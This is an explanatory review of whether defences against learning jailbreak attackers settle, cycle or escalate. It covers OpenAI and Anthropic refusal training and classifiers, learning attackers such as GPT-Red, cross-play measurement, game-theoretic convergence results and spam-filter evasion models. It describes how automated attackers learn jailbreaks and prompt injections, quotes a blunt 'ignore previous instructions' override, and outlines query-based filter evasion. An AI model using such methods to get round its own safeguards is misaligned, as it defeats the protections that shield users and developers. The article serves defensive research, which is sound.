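# Do defences against learning jailbreak attackers settle or cycle? Evidence from game theory, spam, malware and language models

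## Jailbreaks, learning attackers and what it means for a contest to settle

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Attackers now also train models to search for them, and developers retrain their systems on the jailbreaks found. The attacker is the person or model that searches for jailbreaks, and the defender is the model or filter meant to resist them. Their contest could settle into a stable state, cycle or escalate without end. Developers usually report the share of attacks that succeed, which is compatible with all three outcomes.

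In prompt injection, a related attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model from its user's task. Some of the largest experiments with learning attackers concern prompt injection. Their results may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a model can be good at ignoring planted instructions and still be bad at recognising a dangerous request.

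### Refusal training and filters

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI teaches a model to refuse in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. The developers create each example by attaching the relevant safety policy to a prompt and having a reasoning model consult the policy and answer. They discard the answer if a second model judges it unsafe. They then delete the policy from the prompt, so the trained model has to reason from the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, grading models score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

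OpenAI's older method scored a reply on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. Yuan and colleagues replaced that score with a product, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *s* is the safety of the reply and *h* its helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 scores 0, however useful it is. A curt refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, which scores lower than an equally safe partial answer with *h* = 0.7. They made the change because the older method was brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about pyrotechnics in neutral wording but refused the same question in slightly more suspicious wording. Both stages adjust tendencies rather than install a rule that holds for every phrasing, so a jailbreak is a phrasing for which the tendency fails.

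Developers therefore put a second system beside the model, a filter, or classifier, that detects and blocks dangerous exchanges. An early version at Anthropic used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply alone. Testers got past it by eliciting replies that looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. To save money, they screen all the traffic with a cheap detector, which passes only the suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.

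A model's owner can also update a separate filter much more often than the model itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a large model is slow and costly, so its refusals can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks.

### How an attacker learns

The simplest automated attacker sends many variants of a request and keeps those that work, but it doesn't get better at finding attacks. A learning attacker does. One example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker model receives a goal and one place where it may insert text. It writes a draft, sends it to the defender, sees the result, and revises. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits one final version. The training program checks that this version follows the rules of the exercise, runs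 the defender on it, and gives a reward if the attack reaches its goal. An attack that breaks the rules gets zero reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices that led to a reward more likely in later attempts.

The attacker uses its failures both when it edits a draft and when training changes the attacker itself. Early in training, GPT-Red produced blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced long texts that imitated the defender's own reasoning. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues use a graded reward that measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible, so the attacker can also learn from near misses.

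### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a defender on attacks found against it, usually in repeated rounds. Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 harmful goals (the numbers here are invented), and an attacker finds working jailbreaks for 300 of them. The developer retrains the model on those 300 attacks, rewarding safe replies, and then tests it on harmless requests, including some that look suspicious. If the model used to refuse 2% of these and now refuses 9%, it has learned to refuse too much, so the developer adjusts the training and tries again. Once the model passes this test, the developer releases it. The attacker, which has also had time to learn, then searches again. Most of the 300 old attacks fail, but the attacker finds new ones for 150 goals.

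Co-training shrinks this round to a single training step and repeats it many times. It trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, and is called self-play when one model takes both roles or the two learn simultaneously. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model takes both roles. As attacker it rewrites a seed request, and as defender it answers the rewritten request. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. These judgements are used to train the model in both roles. Some of the seeds are harmless, and the attacker also scores if it gets the defender to refuse one of those, because otherwise the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

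### What the rates measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed, and the two shares can differ greatly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates mostly count goals, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many tries worked. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 sampled replies per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with only one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of quantity from the defender's side, counting the model as successful over a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

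Errors by the judge can also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's mistakes lean towards "harmful" on one system and towards "safe" on the other, so the measured rates average 60% and 46%. The measured rate can therefore change when a developer switches judges, or when a new model's writing style causes the judge to misclassify its responses, even if safety has not changed.

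Two further measures track how a defence affects harmless requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly blocks. Over-refusal is when the model itself refuses a harmless request. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, against 0.38% for the earlier generation. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Anthropic has also deliberately accepted more false positives. For its Claude Fable 5 model, it widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Any defender can lower its attack success rate in this way, so the rate is not very informative without a matching figure for harmless requests.

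### Four outcomes and a test that separates them

Suppose the measurements are sound and the rounds go on for years. The contest might end with a fixed policy on both sides, where the attacker finds nothing better than what it already does and retraining no longer changes the defender. The attacker's success rate need not be zero at that point, and might stay at, say, 20%.

Alternatively, the success rate holds steady while tactics keep changing. In football penalty kicks, for example, kickers and goalkeepers vary their choice of side from one kick to the next, but the share of goals barely changes. Both this outcome and the fixed policy count as settling, because further rounds no longer change the results.

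In a cycle, the contest returns to earlier states, and attacks that were once defeated work again. In an escalation, both sides make lasting improvements, and later versions are stronger against all earlier opponents. Researchers who evolved competing robots in simulation hoped for escalation, but according to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), the early attempts consistently produced cycles after an initial period of real progress.

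A falling success rate is not enough to distinguish these outcomes, because it measures each attacker only against the defender of the time. The rate may fall because the defender has improved in general, because it has specialised against the current attacker and become weaker against other attacks, or because the attacker is stuck on a few stale tactics. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a record of progress, since the opponents are changing too. In their simulation, two populations of rock-paper-scissors players kept adapting to beat each other, and after about 40 generations both were back where they had started.

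The remedy is to save every version of the attacker and defender, then play each attacker against each defender. The success rates form a table called a cross-play matrix. Bader-Natal and Pollack credit the idea to Cliff and Miller, who used such tables in the 1990s for simulated pursuers and evaders. In each of the three invented contests below, attacker 1 trained against defender 1, defender 2 then trained on attacker 1's attacks, attacker 2 trained against defender 2, and so on.

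| Contest | Attacker | Against defender 1 | Against defender 2 | Against defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Settling | 2 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Settling | 3 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Cycling | 1 | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Cycling | 2 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Cycling | 3 | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Escalation | 1 | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Escalation | 2 | 55% | 20% | 7% |
| Escalation | 3 | 75% | 45% | 20% |

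A developer who measured only current opponents against each other would record 30%, 20% and 20% in all three contests, but the other cells differ. In the settling contest, versions 2 and 3 perform identically, for both attacker and defender. In the cycling contest, the attacker has two tactics and the defender guards against whichever it met last, so attacker 1 is nearly useless against defender 2 but works again against defender 3. In the escalating contest, every row falls from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom.

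In a real run, both sides can escalate while the success rate stays almost flat. In the co-training run reported in *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the success rate between matched versions of the attacker and defender stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%, while each side improved steadily against any fixed opponent.

The matrix cannot distinguish a fixed policy from tactics that change while the rate stays steady, because the numbers can be the same, so somebody has to look at the attacks themselves. Three versions are far too few to establish a cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock found that even with hundreds, an irregular cycle leaves a patchwork that random wandering among strategies could also produce. Of 22 published matrices they collected, ten had this ambiguous patchwork, eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress, and none had the regular diagonal bands of a textbook cycle.

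Saved opponents also all come from one contest, so a defender may beat all of them and still lose to an opponent from outside it. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* therefore distinguishes progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents, and estimates the last using opponents from independent runs.

### Forgetting, and where a long record exists

Cycles need forgetting, a defender's loss of resistance to attacks it had earlier learned to stop. Yu and colleagues put a number on it. Take the set *H* of attacks that worked against the defender at an earlier time *t*₀, replay each one against the defender at a later time *t*, and average the change:

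$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H}\left[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right]$$

Here ASR(*x*) is the success rate of a single attack *x* over repeated tries. A positive *F* means the old attacks now work better than they did at first.

Suppose three attacks beat January's defender on 60%, 40% and 20% of tries. After retraining, in March, they work on 10%, 5% and 0%. By June, after more rounds against newer attacks, they work on 50%, 40% and 30%. The changes from January to June are −10, 0 and +10 points, so *F* = 0, which indicates no forgetting. But the changes from March to June are +40, +35 and +30 points, an average of 35, so the defender has lost nearly everything it learned by March. The formula's baseline is the defender that the attacks first beat. Because that defender was weak, *F* can be zero or negative even when the model has learned a defence and then lost it. A test for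 cycles should also compare the latest defender with the best one in between.

All these tests need saved copies of old attacks and old defenders, and for jailbreaks the record is short. Piet and colleagues' dated collection runs from February to December 2023. Spam and malware filtering have the longest comparable record. For decades, spammers and malware writers have tested their work against current filters, changed what failed and tried again, while filter makers have retrained on what got through and tried not to block ordinary mail and programs. Researchers have dated samples from that contest and can run old detectors on new attacks. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software and find that jailbreaks change over time similarly to malware. The comparison fits a separate filter, which they could retrain every week, better than a model's own refusals, which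 change only when the developer retrains the model.

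## What game theory predicts when two learners train against each other

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game specifies each player's options and the result of every combination. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The contest over jailbreaks is close to zero-sum, since the attacker wants a high success rate and the defender wants a low one.

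A made-up game can illustrate most of what mathematicians have proved about learners that train against each other. The attacker has two tactics, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. Tactic A succeeds on 80% of tries when the defender isn't guarding against it and 10% when it is. Tactic B succeeds on 60% of tries when the defender isn't guarding against it and 20% when it is.

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
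|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 10% | 80% |
| Attacker uses B | 60% | 20% |

### Why best responses go round in circles

A best response is the choice that does best against what the opponent is doing now. Suppose the defender starts by guarding against A. The attacker's best response is B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The developer retrains the defender on B, and B's success rate falls to 20%. The attacker goes back to A, which succeeds 80% of the time. The developer retrains on A, and A's success rate falls to 10%. The defender is now guarding against A again, so the same four moves repeat for ever. A developer who measures only after retraining will record 20%, 10%, 20%, 10% and may think the defence is holding.

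No cell of the table is stable, because in each one either the attacker or the defender gains by switching. An equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, exists here only if both sides use mixed strategies, which choose among several actions with fixed probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the defender guards A. The two tactics then succeed at these rates:

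$$\text{A: } 0.1q+0.8(1-q)=0.8-0.7q \qquad\quad \text{B: } 0.6q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.4q$$

If the defender guards against tactic A with probability *q* and against tactic B otherwise, A succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.7*q* and B with probability 0.2 + 0.4*q*. The attacker will use whichever tactic has the higher success rate. Raising *q* lowers A's rate and raises B's, so the defender does best where they are equal, at *q* = 6/11. If the attacker uses A with probability *p*, the success rate is 0.6 − 0.5*p* when the defender guards against A and 0.2 + 0.6*p* when it guards against B. These are equal at *p* = 4/11. At this equilibrium the attack succeeds about 42% of the time (46/110). The attacker uses A, its stronger tactic, only about a third of the time because the defender guards against it more often.

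Every zero-sum game with finitely many options has such an equilibrium, with a single success rate called the value of the game. Daskalakis and Pan explain in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) that each player can secure this value whatever the other does. Here, a defender that guards A with probability 6/11 loses at most 42% of tries on average, even if the attacker knows the probability. But two learners won't necessarily find the equilibrium.

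### A better guard that retraining removes

Now give the defender a third option, a guard against both tactics. It holds A to 10% and B to 20%, but makes the model refuse an extra 5% of harmless requests. Suppose the developer counts a point of over-refusal as equal to a point of attack success. The developer's total costs are then:

| | Guards A | Guards B | Guards both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 10 | 80 | 15 |
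| Attacker uses B | 60 | 20 | 25 |

As long as the developer keeps the double guard, the attacker's best option is B, which works 20% of the time. Recent attacks are then all B, and against those the developer loses 25 points with the double guard but only 20 by guarding B alone. Resistance to A now seems to add only over-refusal, so a developer who retrains only on recent attacks will drop it, and A will work 80% of the time again. If the next round of training then uses only A attacks, the developer loses 10 points by guarding A alone and 15 with the double guard, so the old cycle resumes.

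The developer lowers the measured loss at every step, so the problem lies in the choice of training attacks. If a share *p* of them use A, the loss is 20 + 60*p* from guarding B alone and 25 − 10*p* from guarding both. Guarding both gives the lower loss once *p* exceeds 1/14, so the developer would keep doing it if old attacks made up about 7% of the training data.

In the equilibrium of this larger game, the defender guards both tactics with probability 6/7 and only B with probability 1/7, while the attacker uses A with probability 1/14. Each tactic then succeeds on 20% of tries, less than half the rate in the smaller game.

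Theorems about best responses in zero-sum games still apply here, although the game isn't strictly zero-sum because the attacker doesn't care about over-refusal. The over-refusal penalty depends only on the defender's choice, so giving the attacker the 5 points the defender loses would make the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's best tactic.

### Learning from the whole record

One way to stop chasing the latest move is to respond to everything the opponent has done so far. In fictitious play, a procedure that George Brown proposed around 1950, each player counts how often the opponent has used each option and chooses the best response to those overall frequencies. In the two-tactic game, the attacker uses A whenever the defender has guarded A in fewer than 6/11 of past rounds. The defender guards A whenever the attacker has used A in more than 4/11 of them. If both move at the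 same time and start with A, the first eleven rounds go like this:

| Rounds | Attacker | Defender | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | guards A | 10% |
| 2–3 | B | guards A | 60% |
| 4–6 | B | guards B | 20% |
| 7–8 | A | guards B | 80% |
| 9–11 | A | guards A | 10% |

The players still cycle through the same choices, but their records are approaching the equilibrium. After eleven rounds the defender has guarded A six times, which is its equilibrium share. The attacker has also used A six times, but its equilibrium share is four. The best tactic against the defender's record would succeed 41.8% of the time, and the best guard against the attacker's record would hold the attacker's success rate to 32.7%. The difference, 9.1 percentage points, measures how far the two records are from equilibrium.

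Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that this gap shrinks to zero in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, whether the players move simultaneously or in turn. The proof builds up from smaller games. If a player doesn't use some option for a long stretch, play in that stretch is the same as in a smaller game without the option, for which the result already holds. If every option is used, each player's options must have similar running totals, which limits the gap directly.

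The theorem gives no useful guarantee of speed. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap after *t* rounds shrinks like *t*^(−1/2), so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample, but it depended on choosing between equally good options in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed that dependence with a game in which each player has ten options. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that progress in each is undone by the others, and halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then gave a computer-checked proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number *k* from 2 up, they build a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 options per player in which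 the gap shrinks like *t*^(−1/*k*). With 76 options, halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are specially constructed, and some simpler families do converge at Karlin's rate. Still, a contest can converge so slowly that it appears not to be converging over any period a developer could observe.

Tactics can keep changing even when the success rate converges. If the double guard instead held both tactics to 20%, the developer would lose 25 points against either, and any attacker who used A between 1/12 and 7/10 of the time would be in equilibrium. Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in games of this kind the attacker's record never settles, provided it starts outside that range. While the record is inside the range, the developer almost always uses the double guard, so the attacker has no reason to switch and keeps using one tactic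 until its record leaves the range. The developer's reaction then pushes the record back. In Moon's simulation of a similar game, one option's share was still swinging between a quarter and three quarters after 10,000 rounds.

### When even the averages cycle

Robinson's theorem needs the zero-sum condition or a substitute for it. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley gave a game in which fictitious play fails to converge. Both players name a number from 1 to 3. The first scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores if its number is one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. Nobody scores in the remaining three combinations, so the players are rivals who also share an interest in avoiding those combinations.

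The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time. Under fictitious play, they instead cycle through the six scoring combinations in a fixed order, staying longer at each one every time round. These runs grow exponentially, so the latest is always long enough to shift the averages over all past play, which keep circling the equilibrium without ever converging to it. Shapley suggested that play fails to converge in this way only if the game combines coordination with competition and gives each player at least three options.

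The two-tactic game is too small to produce Shapley's cycles. According to Moon, other researchers have shown that fictitious play converges whenever one player has only two options, whatever the payoffs, apart from some degenerate cases. Real attackers have many more tactics, and their interests aren't exactly opposed to the developer's. For instance, a jailbreak may produce an answer that embarrasses the developer but is useless to the attacker. Under these conditions convergence is no longer guaranteed, though play won't necessarily cycle.

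### Learners that change gradually

Training a neural network shifts probabilities a little at a time rather than replacing one pure strategy with another. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that for a large family of learning rules these gradual shifts don't damp the cycle. A learner of this type adds up how well each option would have done so far and favours those with the highest totals. A penalty, called the regularizer, stops it from putting all its weight on one option. In multiplicative weights, the best-known rule in the family, the learner multiplies an option's probability by a larger factor after a good result than after a bad one.

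The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, and it assumes that learning is continuous rather than in steps. Under these conditions, almost every starting point leads to recurrence: the pair of strategies returns as close as one likes to where it started, infinitely often. For multiplicative weights in the two-tactic game, the reason is that the following quantity never changes:

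$$\tfrac{4}{11}\ln p+\tfrac{7}{11}\ln(1-p)+\tfrac{6}{11}\ln q+\tfrac{5}{11}\ln(1-q)$$

It is highest at the equilibrium, *p* = 4/11 and *q* = 6/11, and lower everywhere else. Two learners that start away from the equilibrium can therefore never reach it, and circle it in a closed loop. As the guard on A weakens, the attacker shifts towards A. The defender then strengthens that guard, the attacker shifts towards B, and so on.

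If the equilibrium leaves some options unused, the learners first abandon those options and then cycle among the rest. In the game with the double guard, the defender would stop guarding A alone and then keep shifting between the double guard and guarding B alone. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that such learners settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it assigns each side one fixed choice.

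Actual training moves in steps, which makes things worse. Write *x* and *y* for the distances of *p* and *q* from their equilibrium values. The success rate in the two-tactic game is then 0.418 − 1.1*xy*. If each side takes a step in the direction that most improves its own result, the distances change as follows, where *k* is 1.1 times the step size:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+k\,x_t$$

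Squaring and adding shows that every step multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1 + *k*². With *k* = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step and doubles about every 139 steps, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The distance grows because each step is a straight line tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so it ends outside that circle. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, 2021) gives the same explanation for the regularized learners in general, which circle the equilibrium in continuous time and move away from it in discrete steps.

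*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reports that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights ends up close to pure strategies and fluctuates erratically among them. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports similar behaviour for a random version. The average strategies in this version approach an approximate equilibrium even as the current strategies move away from it. Once the current strategies leave a given region of well-mixed play, their expected time to return is infinite.

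The order of the updates also matters. Bailey shows that if the players take turns, so that each responds to the other's newest strategy, the spiral becomes an approximate loop again and the average converges quickly. This result covers gradient learning in games where strategies can be numbers of any size, so it doesn't transfer directly to probabilities. But it suggests that simultaneous and alternating co-training could behave differently in the same contest.

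### The average and the latest model

These results repeatedly distinguish the average strategy from the current one. To play the average, a developer would save every version of the defender and pick one at random for each request. In the two-tactic game, this would hold the attacker's success rate to about 42% in the long run. The latest version alone might guard only against B and lose to A 80% of the time.

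Developers normally deploy only the latest model. Running dozens of old models side by side would be expensive, and most would be less capable than the newest. Averaging the weights of the saved models is cheaper, but it doesn't generally produce a model that behaves like a random choice among them.

Choosing a version at random is also a poor defence against an attacker who can try again. If each try meets a freshly chosen version, an attacker who succeeds 42% of the time against the mixture has a 93% chance (1 − 0.582⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries. Against the double guard, where each try succeeds 20% of the time, the chance is 67%. The more useful property against jailbreaks is therefore last-iterate convergence, in which the latest strategy itself approaches the equilibrium.

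### What restores convergence

Averaging can still help if the developer turns the average into a single model. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists Fictitious Self-Play as the adaptation of fictitious play to games with several moves. In the neural-network version, one network learns a best response while another learns to imitate the player's own past best responses. The second network approximates the player's average strategy, and a developer could deploy it. In the two-tactic game, though, it would still guard A on some requests and B on others.

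Optimistic updates change the learning rule instead. Each player assumes that the opponent will repeat its last change, and responds to the position that would result. This replaces *y*ₜ in the equations above with 2*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁, and *x*ₜ in the same way. With *k* = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5% per step instead of growing by that amount. The spiral turns inwards because each player starts to turn back before the opponent has finished moving.

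A third remedy pulls each player towards a fixed reference strategy. Suppose that after every step both players in the two-tactic game move 1% of the way back to an even split between their options. With *k* = 0.1 the outward drift is 0.5% per step, so the pull outweighs it and the spiral turns inwards. The players settle with the attacker using A 37.0% of the time and the defender guarding it 55.9% of the time, close to the equilibrium figures of 36.4% and 54.5%. Against this defender, the best attacker gets only about half a percentage point more than the value of the game.

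*Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki, 2022) proves a general result of this type for continuous-time learning. With a pull of strength *μ*, the current strategies approach a resting point exponentially fast. At that point, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most 2*μ*. A stronger pull steadies the learners but leaves them further from the true equilibrium. To reduce this error, Abe and colleagues replace the reference strategy with the current one at regular intervals. Developers of language models often use a similar pull by penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version. The penalty steadies training, but if the earlier version was weak against some tactic, it also keeps the model near that weakness.

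The remaining remedy is to train against a population of past opponents. Fictitious play already does this, because each player responds to the record of all earlier opponents. But the latest move is a best response to that record, so in the game with only two guards, the newest defender always leaves one tactic unblocked. A population helps more when a single defence does well against all its members, as the double guard does.

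Even then, the outcome depends on how the developer weights the old attacks. Suppose the attacker used A in ten rounds and has used B ever since. If all rounds count equally, A's share of the record falls below 1/14 after round 140, and the developer drops the double guard again. In the long run, a developer following fictitious play drops it in one round out of seven. If the developer reserves a tenth of the training attacks for A, no matter how long ago A was last used, the developer loses 24 points with the double guard and 26 when guarding B alone. The developer therefore keeps the double guard, the attacker keeps using B, and the contest settles at a 20% success rate.

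### Where the assumptions fail for large neural networks

The proofs treat a strategy as a list of probabilities that a learner can adjust directly. In a language model, the same weights produce the responses to every tactic, so an update that teaches the model to resist B also changes how it responds to A. The model may lose its guard against A even when keeping it would have no downside. Or training on B may teach it something that also helps against A, so that it can guard against both with almost no downside. A developer can't use game theory to work out which will happen. The success rate is also a much more complicated function of the weights than of the probabilities, so the calculations for optimistic updates and reference strategies no longer guarantee anything.

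Robinson's theorem also assumes a fixed, finite list of options. An attacker can write an enormous number of different texts and may invent tactics that nobody had listed. Even if the list is fixed, the general guarantee on how fast play converges weakens as the list grows. For *m* and *n* options, the bound that follows from Robinson's proof shrinks like *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)), where *t* is the number of rounds. With only 100 options on each side, halving the bound would take 2¹⁹⁸ times as many rounds.

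In fictitious play, each player finds the exact best response, but a trained attacker finds only the attacks its search reaches. If the search gets stuck, the success rate stops changing and the contest seems to have settled, even though a better attack exists. A stable success rate in co-training is therefore weaker evidence of an equilibrium than it would be if both players found exact best responses, as the theorems assume.

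Many of the proofs also assume that after each round a player learns how every option would have done, whereas an attacker model usually sees only the results of the attacks it tried. In simulations with this limited feedback, Abe and colleagues found that their method still converged, while the ordinary and optimistic regularized learners did not. But those simulations used small games, in which the learners could try every option many times.

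Finally, the theorems assume fixed payoffs. Each time a developer releases a more capable model, changes its refusal policy or adds a filter, the success rates in the table change and the equilibrium moves. If this happens faster than the learners can adapt, they may never get near an equilibrium, even with learning rules that would converge in a fixed game.

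## Mathematical models of filters and the people who evade them

The two-tactic game took each tactic's success rate as given. Models of spam filtering start instead with how much an attacker loses by disguising an item and how much the filter's owner loses by making a mistake. These models differ on whether the contest settles, mostly because they make different assumptions about those losses and about who moves first.

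### Costs and gains in the evasion game

The defender chooses a filter, which passes some items and blocks the rest. The attacker has an item to get past the filter and may alter it first. If the item gets through, the attacker gains an amount *G*, minus a penalty for the alterations. The penalty may be effort or lost effect, since an advertisement that avoids the word "free" probably sells less. The attacker therefore looks for the alteration that passes the filter with the smallest penalty, and makes it only if that penalty is less than *G*. The defender loses something for every bad item that gets through, and usually much more for every good item the filter blocks.

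*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave these quantities point values. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each added word. The filter's owner gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed piece of spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked.

### A filter that anticipates the spammer

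Dalvi and colleagues studied naive Bayes, then the standard method of spam filtering. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 0 and an advertisement scores 5. If the spammer adds "linguistics" (−2.5), "meeting" (−2) and "regards" (−1), the total falls to −0.5 and the message gets through. The spammer's payoff, which is separate from the filter's score, falls by 3 for adding the words and rises by 20 for evading the filter.

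In the model, the spammer knows every score and assumes that the filter's owner won't react. The owner knows the spammer's costs and gains, and can therefore work out which disguise the spammer would choose for any message *x*. Call that disguise *A*(*x*). The probability that a piece of spam arrives looking like *x*′ is then the total probability of all the originals that the spammer would turn into *x*′:

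$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

The new filter uses this probability in place of the original one, so the disguised advertisement now counts as likely spam. The change also helps legitimate mail. An undisguised message that looks mildly like spam is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The anticipating filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the anticipating filter missed 164.

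In those tests each side moved only once. When the researchers let the game continue, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter owner's average payoff alternated between two values. The spammer filled spam with words the filter treated as innocent, so the retrained filter stopped treating them that way. The spammer then dropped those words, and the next filter treated them as innocent again. Each new filter took its word scores only from the latest round, the same fault as retraining only on recent attacks. Keeping older spam in the training data would probably have broken this cycle.

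An equilibrium may exist even where repeated play doesn't reach it. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each possible alteration either lowers the evader's utility by one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open. Computing an equilibrium directly is rarely practical, because even five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages and about 4.3 billion ways to filter them.

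### Learning a filter by testing it

Real spammers don't know a filter's scores. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) models an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones get through. The attacker starts with an ideal piece of spam, which the filter blocks, and some other message that the filter lets through. The attacker then tries to find a message that gets through with as few changes from the ideal as possible.

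For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, their method starts from the message that passes the filter and works back towards the attacker's ideal message. The attacker undoes one change at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes, and also tries replacing two changes with a single different one. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than two of the current ones combined, and the attacker would have found that swap.

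This works for any linear filter, meaning one that adds up a score for each feature, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features. Lowd and Meek also proved that telling whether a given feature affects such a filter at all can be computationally infeasible, so an attacker can evade a filter that it couldn't reconstruct.

They tried the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The table gives medians for the runs in which the attacker found a starting point, which excludes 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

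| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Changes needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

With the point values Dalvi and colleagues used, an attacker who gains 20 points by evading the filter would come out ahead after making 10 changes but not after making 23. So a filter can stop an attacker without being impossible to evade, as long as the attacker would lose more points by making the changes than they would gain by evading it.

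The filter stays fixed throughout, so these results describe the attacker's best response, not a contest in which both sides adapt. Lowd and Meek left open whether what the attacker learns would remain useful against a frequently retrained filter. If the owner retrains the filter before the attacker has finished 25,000 tests, some of the earlier answers will be out of date.

### When further changes stop paying

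Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked where the contest would end. In their model, the attacker first chooses how to alter all its items, and the defender then trains the best filter against the altered items. The attacker anticipates this, so it picks the alteration that gives it the highest payoff after the filter has adapted. Each item that gets through earns the attacker 1 minus *a* times the size of the alteration.

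The game stops when the attacker would lose more than it gained from another alteration, and another change to the filter would add too many false positives to be worthwhile. Kantarcioglu and colleagues show that neither player has a reason to move from this point, even if they repeat the game any finite number of times.

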